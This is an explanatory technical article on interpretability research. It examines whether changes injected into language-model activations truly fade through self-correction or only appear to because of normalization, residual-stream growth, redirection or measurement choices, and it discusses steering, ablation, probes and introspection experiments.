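# When a change injected into a language model's activations seems to fade: self-correction or measurement artifact?

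## What does it mean for an injected change to fade?

A language model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and passes them through a stack of layers to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The vectors inside the model are its activations. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, often edit these activations while the model runs. They add a vector, rescale or rotate the existing one, or remove a single component's output. They then compare this perturbed run with a clean run, in which the same model processes the same input without the edit.

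In many of these experiments, the difference between the two runs seems to shrink within a few layers of the edit. Some researchers conclude that the model repairs or corrects itself. But the difference can also seem to shrink without any correction, because of the network's ordinary arithmetic or the quantity the experimenter chose to plot.

In a typical case, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected vectors for concepts such as "betrayal" into Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer open model from Meta. Over the following layers, the perturbed activations turned back toward the clean ones, and the part of the difference along the injected direction decayed exponentially. They concluded that the network "actively attenuates perturbations". *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) reports a similar result in diffusion language models, which generate text by refining a whole noisy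 sequence over many steps. After an edit at layer 6, classifiers that estimate the model's internal representation of time gave almost the same readings in the last layers as in the clean run, except when the edit pushed toward extreme values.

Other edits grow as they pass through later layers. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), the angle between the edited and unedited activations of the last token rose from about 12° at the layer of the edit to more than 40° at the final layer. Since edits don't always fade, each case of fading needs its own explanation.

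### The residual stream and the tools for editing it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer keeps the vector it receives and adds its own output to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream at any layer as the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all components up to that point. Researchers therefore say that components "read from" and "write to" the stream.

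Each layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from one token position to another. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately, and much of a model's factual recall seems to happen in the MLPs. In most current models, a normalization step before each block rescales the incoming vector to a standard length, so the block receives the direction of the stream but hardly any information about its overall size. The stream itself continues past the block at full length.

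After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Experiments on fading repeatedly use steering, ablation and probes. Steering adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. Experimenters often obtain v by averaging activations over texts that show a trait and subtracting the average over texts that lack it. Ablation removes a component's output or replaces it with zero, an average, or the component's output on another input. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. As Barez and colleagues stress, a successful probe shows only that the information is present.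 The information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer.

Steering and ablation both add a vector to the residual stream. If an attention head writes the vector a, replacing its output with zero is the same as adding −a. Both interventions create a deviation, the perturbed residual stream minus the clean one, which the experimenter can follow from layer to layer.

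### How a deviation travels

Let h(l) be the clean residual stream as it enters layer l, and let F be everything that the layer adds to it, with attention, MLP and both normalization steps included. F differs from layer to layer. The update is

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l)).

In the perturbed run the stream enters the layer as h(l) + d(l), where d(l) is the deviation, and leaves it as h(l) + d(l) + F(h(l) + d(l)). Subtracting the clean update from the perturbed one gives

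d(l+1) = d(l) + [F(h(l) + d(l)) − F(h(l))].

The term in square brackets is the layer's response, which is how much its output differs between the two runs. The deviation at any later layer is the original injection plus the sum of all layer responses since the injection.

If the later layers write the same thing in both runs, every bracket is zero and the deviation reaches the end of the network at its original length. In absolute terms, then, the baseline is no fading. The deviation gets shorter only if some layer writes something different in the perturbed run and that difference points at least partly against the deviation.

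*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) uses the same decomposition for the logits of a steered model. The term αv "persists to the output via residual (skip) connections", and a remainder collects what the later layers add. This remainder contains the full output of those layers in the steered run, so subtracting their clean output gives the response as defined here.

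The baseline does not predict what a real model will do. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* warns against the common mistake of inferring from the additive architecture that a later state must equal the clean state plus v, or plus some simple function of v. Every layer after the edit receives a changed input, and both the MLP and the normalization are non-linear, so all the later outputs change in ways that the architecture alone does not predict. Only measurement can show the size and direction of these responses. Because the residual stream usually lengthens with depth, the angle in *One Model, Many Minds* would have shrunk if the later layers had not responded to the edit. It grew instead, so those layers must have added to the change.

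### The opposing fraction

A single number can express how far a layer writes against a deviation. Call the response r. The opposing fraction is

φ = −(r · d) / |d|²,

minus the inner product of response and deviation, divided by the squared length of the deviation. At φ = 0 the layer leaves the component along d alone. At φ = 1 it cancels that component completely, and above 1 it overshoots. A negative φ means that the layer reinforces the deviation.

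Suppose the stream has only two coordinates and the clean state is (3, 1). An experimenter adds d = (0, 2), making the perturbed state (3, 3). The next layer writes (1, 0.5) in the clean run and (1.6, −0.5) in the perturbed run, so the response is (0.6, −1). Its inner product with d is −2 and the squared length of d is 4, so φ is 0.5. The clean state moves to (4, 1.5) and the perturbed state to (4.6, 2.5), which leaves a deviation of (0.6, 1). The deviation's component along d has halved, and its total length has fallen from 2 to about 1.17.

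Now let the layer write (3, −0.5) in the perturbed run instead. The response becomes (2, −1) and φ is still 0.5, but the new deviation is (2, 1), with a length of about 2.24. The two runs are further apart than before, although the layer has cancelled half of what the experimenter put in. In general

|d(l+1)|² = (1 − φ)² |d(l)|² + |s|²,

where s is the sideways part of the response, at right angles to d. A positive opposing fraction shortens the deviation only if the sideways part is small enough.

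Layers that each cancel a little of an injected change can together remove most of it. If each of twenty layers cancels a tenth of the deviation that reaches it and adds nothing perpendicular to it, about 12 percent of the original deviation remains. A smooth exponential decay therefore doesn't require a component dedicated to correction.

For small deviations, the response is approximately the layer's Jacobian matrix multiplied by d. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) use this approximation to sort directions by what a layer does to them. They make the Jacobian symmetric, which leaves φ unchanged, and compute its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of −1 marks a direction the layer fully reverses (φ = 1), a value near 0 marks one it leaves untouched, and a positive value marks one it reinforces. They count a perturbation as "corrected" when its inner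 product with the response is negative, which means φ is above zero. This definition is precise, but "corrected" implies much more in everyday use.

### Attenuation and functional repair

Attenuation and functional repair can each occur without the other. Attenuation is a real shrinking of the deviation because later layers add changes that oppose it. Functional repair moves the model's output back toward its clean value by more than normalization and matched control edits would.

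Suppose a layer always halves the stream's component along some direction u. In the clean run, the layer reduces this component from 1 unit to 0.5. In the perturbed run, a steering vector raises the component to 3 units before the layer, which reduces it to 1.5. The deviation from the clean run drops from 2 units to 1, an opposing fraction of 0.5, and a plot would show a clear decay. But the layer has halved the injected part and the useful part alike, so the perturbed run still has three times as much along u as the clean run.

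Real models contain something close to this. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023), an early demonstration, followed the output of one first-layer attention head through a small four-layer transformer. It measured how much of that output remained in the stream with a projection ratio, which has the same form as the opposing fraction with the sign reversed. The output stayed almost intact through the second layer. In the third, six of the eight attention heads wrote against it and together removed about 90 percent. When the experimenters hid the first head's output from those six heads, 91 percent of it survived the third layer's attention, compared with 12 percent in normal operation, so the erasure depended on what the first head had written. The model was processing ordinary text, with no fault to repair. The usual interpretation is that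 the stream has limited room and some components clear out content that has served its purpose. The evidence covers only one head in one small model, but an experimenter who injected a vector resembling that head's output might well see it vanish and mistake this routine clearing for self-correction.

Repair can also occur while the deviation grows. Suppose the logit of the right answer is the sum of the two coordinates, and an ablation lowers the second by 2, so that d = (0, −2) and the logit falls by 2. In response, a later head's output changes by (1.5, 0). The opposing fraction is zero and the deviation lengthens from 2 to 2.5, but the logit is now only 0.5 below its original value. If control edits of the same size don't produce a similar recovery, this is functional repair, and a plot of the deviation's length would not show it.

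### The rival explanations

When a change seems to fade, at least six things may have happened, alone or together.

- Later layers may have performed functional repair and brought the output back toward its clean value.
- Normalization may have weakened the edit's effect, because an edit that lengthens the stream makes the rescaling before each block shrink everything the block receives, the edit included.
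- The deviation may have kept its length while the stream around it grew, so that a relative measure such as an angle or a percentage shows dilution.
- The change may have moved into other directions or to other token positions, out of sight of a measurement tied to the original place.
- The edit may have been too weak from the start to alter the behaviour that the experimenter was watching.
- The edit may lie along a direction that later layers never read, in which case it travels to the end intact and has no effect.

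Several of these have direct support. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained separate steering vectors for different layers of a model. It found that when the shift from an early vector reached later layers, it was nearly at right angles to those layers' own vectors, so a measurement along those vectors would have found almost none of the shift. For unread directions, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the map from activations to logits has a large null space, a set of directions along which a small change doesn't affect the output. In its experiments, steering vectors with added components at right angles to the original produced indistinguishable behaviour.

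The Llama result looks less settled when checked against this list. Dilution could explain why the angle returned, but not the decay along the injected direction, which Hahami and colleagues measured in absolute units, so some layers did write against the vector. But a projection onto one direction doesn't show whether the rest of the deviation shrank or grew, or whether the same layers erase the same direction in clean runs. Other experiments in the same paper show that the injection still influenced the answer. When the injection came early, the model correctly identified which of ten sentences had received the vector up to 88 percent of the time. Attention heads had shifted their weight toward the altered sentence one layer after the edit, so at least part of the signal had moved to another token position.

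The probe readings in *Subliminal Clocks* are harder to interpret. They came with a null result, in which steering the early layers had little effect on the output. The model may have corrected the edit, but an edit that was too weak would explain the result nearly as well. Extreme values did leave a trace, but both explanations predict that.

### Consequences for ablation and steering

Researchers ablate a component to learn how much it matters. In the example above, the logit fell by only 0.5 although the component had contributed 2. An experimenter who did not know about the later head would estimate the contribution at 0.5, a quarter of its real size. That estimate would be correct if the logit fell by 0.5 and nothing had compensated for the ablation. Barez and colleagues list such compensation, which they call the hydra effect, among the reasons why finding the mechanism behind a behaviour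 does not guarantee control over it.

The right way to fix a steering vector that fades depends on why it fades. More strength helps a vector that is too weak but does little for one that lies along an unread direction. Where later layers write against the vector, Patrawala and colleagues propose choosing directions that those layers don't counteract, though they leave this for future work. Raising the strength without knowing the cause can also make the model's predictions worse. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found, in a simplified model and then in experiments on eleven language models, that the prediction error on ordinary text rises roughly with the square of the steering strength while that strength is small. At very large strengths, the logits no longer depend on the prompt.

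## Can the choice of measure make a lasting change look as if it faded?

It can. Suppose the clean residual stream has length 10 at some layer, and an experimenter adds a deviation of length 5 at right angles to it. The perturbed stream then has length √(10² + 5²), or about 11.18. Experimenters often compare the two runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Here the cosine similarity is 10/11.18, or about 0.894.

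Over the following layers, the clean stream grows to length 40. Each layer adds the same vector to both runs, at right angles to the deviation, so the deviation keeps its length and direction. The cosine between the two streams is now 40/40.31, or 0.992. On a plot of the cosine, the perturbed run seems to recover, although no layer responded to the edit.

The table compares this case of dilution with two others, in which the stream stays at length 10. Under attenuation, later layers cancel three quarters of the deviation. Under redirection, later layers rotate the deviation without changing its length, so that it ends up at right angles to both the injected direction and the clean stream.

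| Measure | At the edit | Dilution | Attenuation | Redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to the clean run | 0.894 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.894 |
| Norm ratio (perturbed length / clean length) | 1.118 | 1.008 | 1.008 | 1.118 |
| Relative length of the deviation | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Total length of the deviation | 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Raw projection on the injected direction | 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 0 |

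The cosine, the norm ratio and the relative length have the same values under dilution and attenuation. Only a length in absolute units distinguishes the two. The raw projection shrinks under both attenuation and redirection, so an experimenter who plots it also needs the total length to tell them apart.

### Angles and norm ratios

The cosine exaggerates dilution. For a deviation at right angles to the clean stream, it equals 1/√(1 + ρ²), where ρ is the relative length. For small ρ this is about 1 − ρ²/2, so the gap below 1 shrinks with the square of ρ. In the example, ρ falls to a quarter of its old value, but the gap falls to less than a tenth of its old value, from 0.106 to 0.008. The cosine can rise even while the deviation grows. If the deviation had doubled to 10 as the stream grew to 40, the cosine would still have risen to 0.970. An edit that only lengthens the stream leaves the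 cosine at exactly 1.

It is also unclear how close to 1 the cosine must be to count as recovery. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured the cosine between clean activations of Gemma 3 at the same position in different trials. The middle 90 percent of the values lay between 0.997 and 1.000. A cosine of 0.992 would therefore mean that two states were unusually different for that model, though it would look like a full recovery on a plot from 0 to 1.

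*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports an experiment in which the only evidence of repair is an angle. The experiment rotated the part of the stream that lies in a narrow subspace close to the next-token prediction, by an average of 102° across ten models. By the penultimate layer, this component was within 0.2° to 1.7° of its original orientation in seven models and within 5° in the other three. The paper concludes that later layers partly repaired the edit. Dilution could reduce the angle to 1.7° if the clean component grew about 34-fold after the edit without changing direction, and to 0.2° if it grew almost 300-fold. Some real response therefore seems likely in the models with the smallest angles, but the component's length at each layer would have settled the question.

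The norm ratio has the opposite limitation, since it doesn't measure direction. The vectors (10, 0) and (6, 8) have the same length, yet the difference between them has length 8.9. *GEMS* (Deng, 2026), a study of steering with several vectors at once, includes a diagnostic run that added three steering vectors at each of layers 9 to 20 of Qwen3.5-4B, a 32-layer model. At layer 20 the perturbed stream was 3.39 times as long as the clean one. The ratio then fell to 1.59 at layer 30 and 1.09 at the last layer, which Deng describes as partial recovery.

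Most of that decline can be explained without any recovery. If the deviation at layer 20 was at right angles to the clean stream, it was about 65 units long. Assuming it stayed that long while the clean stream grew as Deng measured, we can predict the perturbed length to within 5 percent at every layer from 21 to 29. The prediction fails at the last layer, where it gives 107 and Deng measured 92, so that layer did write something different in the perturbed run than in the clean one. The model's output was still disrupted there, even though the ratio was near 1. The probability of its top token had dropped from 43 to 11 percent, and the entropy of its prediction, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, had roughly doubled.

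### Lengths and projections

Because each block normalizes its input, the relative length roughly indicates how large the edit is in what the next block receives. It is misleading only when someone takes its decline as proof that layers wrote against the edit. The total length is the measure to use for that question, since it cannot change unless some layer responds to the edit. But it counts all directions equally, so it does not show whether the remaining deviation still carries the content of the edit or consists of side effects.

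The raw projection also stays constant unless a layer responds. In a gentler version of Deng's method, which kept the stream's length under control, the deviation's projection onto the main steering direction stayed between 0.66 and 0.75 over layers 22 to 30, with no trend. Over the same layers, the edit's effect on the cosine between the stream and the steering vectors fell by 21 to 29 percent. The comparison is rough because Deng took the two measurements on different texts. Still, an experimenter who had only the cosines would have reported that the edit faded.

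The projection falls only if later layers respond to the edit, but a fall doesn't establish that the edit has lost its influence, as Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) showed in *Steering Awareness*. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to report when a concept vector had been injected, then tracked the resulting deviation in activations from the injection at layer 28 to the last layer, 41. The deviations for different concepts gradually turned toward one shared direction. By layer 41, the deviation's cosine with the injected vector was only 0.44, so the vector's direction accounted for about a fifth of the deviation's squared length.

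Fonseca Rivera and Africa then added vectors at layer 41. Adding the redirected deviation predicted by a fitted formula gave a detection probability of 0.503, compared with 0.502 in an ordinary steered run. Adding the original vector gave 0.326, hardly more than random noise of the same length, so the effect had moved into the new direction. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports similar evidence from a Qwen model. The shifts turned away from later layers' own steering vectors but were still aligned with one another across tokens, with an average cosine to their mean above 0.3 at every layer.

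### Probes and outputs

A probe's reading is in familiar units, such as an estimated time or a probability, but dilution can affect it too. Suppose a property spreads the clean states from −5 to 5 along some direction at an early layer, and from −20 to 20 along the same direction at a later one. A new linear probe trained at the later layer gives that direction a quarter of the weight, so a deviation that stays at 5 shifts the reading by only a quarter as much as before. The drift of probe readings back to their clean values in *Subliminal Clocks* therefore does not by itself show that any layer corrected the edit.

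A probe can also miss information that is present in another form. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) looked for five families of concepts in Gemma 2 2B. A linear readout found none of them before layer 18, but a small nonlinear probe detected one family, sequences, at layer 5 with a score above 0.9.

The change in the output distribution is the measure closest to functional repair, because it concerns what the model does, but it is a poor guide to the deviation itself. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* estimates that 86 to 94 percent of a random perturbation lies in directions that leave the logits unchanged. The rest changes the output only in small, scattered ways that don't push the text toward any one trait. The output can therefore be close to its clean value even when the deviation at the last layer is large. When the output does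 change, the cause may not be the one the experimenter was testing for.

### The yes/no control

Hahami and colleagues ran into this problem when testing whether Llama 3.1 8B can introspect, meaning report on changes to its own activations. They scaled each concept vector to length 1 before applying the injection strength, and injected it only at the tokens of a chosen sentence.

In the simplest task, they asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought in the sentence, and subtracted the logit of "no" from the logit of "yes". Without an injection, the difference was −3.96, meaning the model clearly favored "no". They counted a detection whenever an injection raised this number. By that standard, injections at layer 0 with strength 5 gave an accuracy of 97.3 percent.

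The researchers then repeated the injections with factual questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injection at layer 0 raised the logit for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.22 for these questions and by 3.19 for the detection question. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 logits on average. The injection moved the model toward or away from "yes" regardless of the question, so the apparent detection was an artifact.

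The baseline subtraction made the artifact look larger. A rise of 3.19 from −3.96 still leaves "no" ahead, so on average the model did not claim to detect anything. An experimenter who only counts answers can therefore miss a strong bias. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counted answers in a similar control on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no rise in affirmative ones. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) put 20 control questions to a Qwen and a Llama model, with 15,000 injections each, and found almost no additional "yes" answers. By contrast, *Introspection or confusion?*, a forum post, compared logits in a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model and smaller Qwen and Llama models, and found that they shifted toward "yes" on the control question as well as the detection question.

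The bias does not fully explain the reports in some models. A commenter on that post tried Gemma 2 and found that the answers to the two questions diverged for some concepts but not for others. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, which reported injected thoughts at moderate rates and never reported one when there was no injection. They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between the two vectors, once in each direction. In 23 percent of pairs, both injections led to a detection report, which a push along a single "yes" direction cannot produce.

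In a follow-up, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) again present the correlation of 0.999 as evidence of bias in small models, but in an appendix they present it as proof of genuine detection. The appendix cannot be right, because a general bias would make answers to the control question move in step with answers to the detection question.

### Does the Llama model recover?

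A general push toward "yes" can't explain the results of two other tasks in the original paper, because in both the model has to choose between sentences. In the strength comparison, two sentences received the same vector at different strengths, and the model had to pick the stronger. The experimenters then swapped the strengths so that a preference for one position would cancel out. For injections at layer 3 with strengths 3 and 7, the model was right 83 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. In the localization task, the model had to find the one altered sentence among ten. Accuracy peaked at 88 percent for injections at layer 2 and was still 65 percent at layer 4, against 10 percent by chance. Accuracy fell to chance for injections beyond layer 8 in the localization task and beyond layer 10 in the strength comparison.

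To find out why, the experimenters injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2 and measured how attention from the final token changed. In layer 3, all 32 heads increased their attention most toward the altered sentence. Between 67 and 97 percent of heads did the same in layers 4 to 8. In layers 20 to 31 the average was 37 percent, still above the 20 percent expected by chance.

They also decoded the final token's stream at each layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's last normalization and unembedding to an intermediate state. The right sentence ranked first in 28 percent of trials at layer 4, 60 percent at layer 12 and 72 percent at layer 20. So the model's answer became more accurate with depth, even though it was decoded at a token outside the altered sentence. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more direct evidence that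 later tokens can pick up a signal injected at earlier ones. They stopped the injection before asking the question, so only the stored attention data from earlier tokens could carry the signal. With a prompt that explained how this might work, the model reported an injection in 39.9 percent of the trials that had one, with 0.8 percent false alarms. With the default prompt, the effect was negligible.

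The claim that the network "actively attenuates perturbations" is based on a separate analysis with three measures: the cosine to the clean run, the norm ratio, and the raw projection on the injected vector. The published curves show the cosine and the projection but not the norm ratio.

Dilution would make the cosine return wherever the stream's norm grows with depth, as *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) predicts for this kind of architecture. A run with every later layer's output frozen at its clean value would show how much of the return happens without any response from those layers. The projection may have fallen because the edit was redirected, and redirection may preserve the edit's effect, as in the Gemma 2 experiment. If the experimenters measured the projection at the altered tokens, it would also miss whatever attention had already copied to the final token.

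The omitted norm ratio would have helped show whether the layers shrank the deviation or mostly turned it. If q is the norm ratio and c the cosine, the deviation's length relative to the clean stream is √(q² + 1 − 2qc). Multiplying this by the clean stream's length gives the deviation's total length. If the total length fell along with the projection, the Llama result would be attenuation. If it held steady or grew, the layers mostly turned the deviation rather than removing it. Until someone reports the total length, both explanations remain possible.

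### Why do late injections fail?

Hahami and colleagues use the recovery to explain why only early injections work. They argue that the network removes a late vector before it can influence the answer. But a late vector passes through fewer attenuating layers, so attenuation alone would leave it stronger at the output than an early one. If each layer removed a tenth of the projection, a vector added at layer 2 would pass through 29 more layers and keep about 5 percent of it, while one added at layer 20 would pass through 11 and keep about 31 percent.

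Their second reason, which does not depend on recovery, is that the model needs many layers to turn the signal into an answer and a late injection leaves too few. The logit-lens results support this for an injection at layer 20. But a shortage of layers does not explain the failure at layer 11, where 20 layers remain, about as many as the early injection needed. The heads in layers 3 to 8 may be especially good at picking up such signals, but the attention test can't show this. Every injection in that test was at layer 2, so those layers may have responded most strongly only because they came next.

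A further explanation is dose, the length of the injected vector relative to that of the residual stream. A vector of length 5 is half as long as a stream of length 10, but only an eighth as long as a stream of length 40. Because the stream grows across layers, a fixed injection strength gives a smaller relative dose at later layers. The yes/no results fit this pattern. At layer 0, a strength of 2 gave 94 percent adjusted accuracy, whereas at layer 4, a strength of 5 gave only 70 percent. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the uneven effect of a fixed strength across the layers of Gemma 2 2B to the growing stream.

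Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, removed this confound by setting the strength as a share of the stream's length at each layer. They measured how much a vector for a concept such as Paris raised the probability of matching words relative to words for a control such as Tokyo. The effect grew with depth, and in the Qwen3 models, where they searched most finely, the best layer was always about 0.8 of the way through. This shows that a late edit can affect the output. But making "Paris" more likely doesn't require moving information between tokens, so the result leaves open whether localization needs the injection to start at an early layer.

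Other detection experiments succeed with late injections. Macar and colleagues got the best results in Gemma 3 27B at layer 37 of 62. The fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model that Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested detected 35 percent of vectors injected a quarter of the way through the model, 88 percent of those injected two thirds of the way through, and 77 percent of those injected at 83 percent of the depth. They left the vectors at their natural lengths instead of scaling them to 1, and they injected at the last token of the prompt, where the signal had little distance to travel.

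In a follow-up, Hahami, Sinha and Jain trained a 16-layer Llama model on injections at random layers, then tested it on the localization task at six layers from 0 to 15. Its accuracy averaged 60.6 percent. Perfect scores at layers 0, 3 and 6, with chance performance at 9, 12 and 15, would average only 55 percent, so the trained model must have located some injections in the second half of the network. Training may have changed how the layers treat an injected vector, so this result may not apply to the original model. Repeating the original layer sweep with strengths proportional to the stream's length would show how much of the failure at late layers is due to injection strength.

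## How much fading can normalization produce by itself?

In most current models, normalization cannot directly shrink an injected change in the residual stream, because it acts only on the copy of the stream that each block reads. But as the stream grows, normalization can reduce the injected change in the copies that later blocks read by a factor of roughly four to nine over 30 layers. After an ablation, normalization can also restore part of a lost logit even though no layer has changed what it writes to the stream.

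### How a normalization layer treats a change

Let n be the number of coordinates in the stream. RMSNorm, which the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use, divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight called a gain:

RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / rms(h), with rms(h) = |h| / √n.

Here γ is the list of gains, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the mean μ of the coordinates. It then divides by their standard deviation σ and adds a learned offset β:

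LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − μ) / σ + β.

Both formulas leave out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so an edit that raises every coordinate by the same amount doesn't change the normalized input to a LayerNorm model's blocks.

To see what RMSNorm does to a small deviation d, start with the direction of the state, h/|h|. Adding d changes the length |h| by (h · d)/|h|, so by the quotient rule the direction changes by

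d/|h| − h(h · d)/|h|³ = (I − hhᵀ/|h|²) d / |h|,

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by √n and the gains gives the Jacobian of RMSNorm:

J = diag(γ) (I − hhᵀ/|h|²) / rms(h).

The matrix in brackets removes the part of d parallel to the state, so a change that only lengthens or shortens the state doesn't affect the block's input. The layer keeps the perpendicular part but divides it by rms(h), so if the state is twice as long, the same deviation changes the block's input half as much.

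The gains complicate this a little because they can amplify a deviation along some coordinates and suppress it along others. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) suggests that the gains are probably also why later blocks write outputs with larger norms. Increasing every coordinate's gain by the same factor makes a block more sensitive to an injected vector, but it amplifies the rest of the input equally, so the vector's share stays the same.

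The Jacobian describes only small changes, but the exact result for a large edit at right angles to the state is easy to compute. If the state has length 10 and the edit has length 5, the sum has length 11.18. Normalizing the sum to length 1 leaves the edit with length 0.45 and the original state with length 0.89. With an edit of length 30, the figures are 0.95 and 0.32. The edit's effect therefore levels off as its strength rises, while the blocks receive the original content at lower and lower strength. In Deng's diagnostic run, where steering made the stream 3.39 times as long, later blocks would have received the original content at about 30 percent of its usual strength.

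This weakening of the original content can indirectly shorten the deviation, even if nothing in the network corrects it. Suppose later layers write 4 units along the injected direction in the clean run, in proportion to the original content they read. With the edit of length 5, they read that content at 89 percent strength and write about 3.6 units. If they don't respond to the edit itself, the deviation falls by about 0.4 units, or 8 percent.

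### Where the normalization sits

All of this assumes pre-norm, where normalization applies only to each block's input. Other transformers normalize elsewhere. In the table, B is an attention or MLP block without normalization.

| Arrangement | Update | Deviation in the stream if no block's output changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (GPT-2, Llama 3, Qwen3) | h + B(Norm(h)) | Keeps its length |
| Post-norm (original transformer) | Norm(h + B(h)) | Usually shrinks at every block |
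| Input and output norm (Gemma 2) | h + Norm(B(Norm(h))) | Keeps its length |
| Output norm only (OLMo 2) | h + Norm(B(h)) | Keeps its length |

In a post-norm model, normalization alone can produce a real decay. Suppose each block adds a vector that is 0.3 times as long as the stream and at right angles to it. This makes the stream √1.09, or about 1.044, times as long, and normalization then divides the whole stream, including the deviation, by this factor. After 30 such blocks, the deviation is 3.6 times shorter in absolute units, although no block's output has changed in response to it. The total length of the deviation is therefore a reliable sign of attenuation only in models that don't normalize the stream itself.

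Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 leave the residual stream unnormalized, but they normalize each block's output. Apart from the effect of the gains, this fixes the output's length, so an edit can change only its direction. OLMo 2 doesn't normalize the input to its blocks, so its MLPs can also respond to a change in the stream's length, which would not affect a pre-norm block.

*Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) says designers moved away from post-norm because it can weaken the gradients that train the early layers, although it keeps the stream's length under control. Pre-norm makes training easier but lets the stream grow without limit. Several recent designs are meant to combine the two benefits. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists some of them, including Peri-Norm, which normalizes each block's output before adding it to the stream. *Hierarchical Residuals* proposes running groups of ordinary pre-norm layers and normalizing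 the main stream only after each group. A deviation in that stream would drop in steps at the group boundaries, and an experimenter who didn't know the architecture could easily mistake those drops for correction by particular layers.

The developers of the Kimi models replaced the sum. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), they call the shrinking share of each layer's output in a growing stream "dilution". Their alternative, Attention Residuals, gives each layer its own weighting of the outputs of earlier layers. In such a model, an injected vector doesn't persist by default, because later layers can give little or no weight to the output that contains it.

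### How fast does the stream grow?

If every layer wrote a vector of the same length in an independent direction, the squared lengths would add up, so the stream's length would grow with the square root of depth. It would only double between layers 10 and 40.

Measured growth is often faster. In 2023, interpretability researchers found that the stream in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, became about 1.045 times as long with each layer from layer 5 to layer 41. Over 30 layers, that is growth by a factor of 1.045³⁰, or about 3.7. This is close to the fourfold growth in the earlier dilution example, so a deviation would seem to fade almost as much without any layer opposing it. The researchers guessed that LayerNorm makes old content hard to delete, because a block's input doesn't include that content's original length, and that models instead make it relatively small by writing new content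 at a larger scale.

Newer models show the same tendency at different rates. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) reports that length grows per layer by a factor of 1.111 in GPT-2 small, 1.077 in Gemma 2 2B and 1.326 in Qwen3 8B, over the range of layers analysed. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that lengths in a 46-layer Gemma model rise from about 3,300 at layer 12 to 29,200 at layer 42. That is almost a ninefold increase, or a factor of 1.075 per layer, close to the rate in the smaller Gemma. Dilution over 30 layers would be more than twice as strong in the 46-layer Gemma as in GPT2-XL.

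The stream does not always grow steadily, however. At Dhor and Chen's rate for Qwen3 8B, it would become nearly 20,000 times as long over the whole network, so the rate probably applies to only part of it. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) supports this. In Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the stream's length stayed fairly stable over the first three quarters of the layers and then rose sharply. A vector added early in such a model would keep its share of the stream for most of the network and then seem to fade suddenly near the end, which on a plot would look like a repair stage in the last layers.

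Normalization can also make a faded edit seem to return, because the stream occasionally gets shorter. In the 46-layer Gemma model, the stream's length fell from 29,200 to 25,100 between layers 42 and 43, so a deviation of constant length would grow 16 percent relative to the stream.

The first token of a text should be analyzed separately, because its stream can be far longer than the others. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, found a spike of 310 times the usual length at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, and of 11 times at layer 7 of Gemma 3 12B. Where the stream is 310 times as long, a vector of fixed length has 1/310 of the effect on the next block's input. Including the first token in an average would distort both the growth rate and the apparent fading.

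A growing stream also makes it harder for later layers to counteract a deviation. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that as the stream lengthens, a layer must write longer vectors to change its direction noticeably. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the length of layer outputs relative to the stream falls sharply around the middle of the network and recovers only in the last few layers. The Jacobian also implies that a block responds less to a fixed deviation as the stream grows, unless its gains or weights grow to compensate. Growth therefore tends to preserve a deviation's absolute length while reducing its share of the stream. It does not explain why adjacent layers would cancel each other's outputs, a pattern discussed in a later section.

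### When an ablated contribution seems to come back

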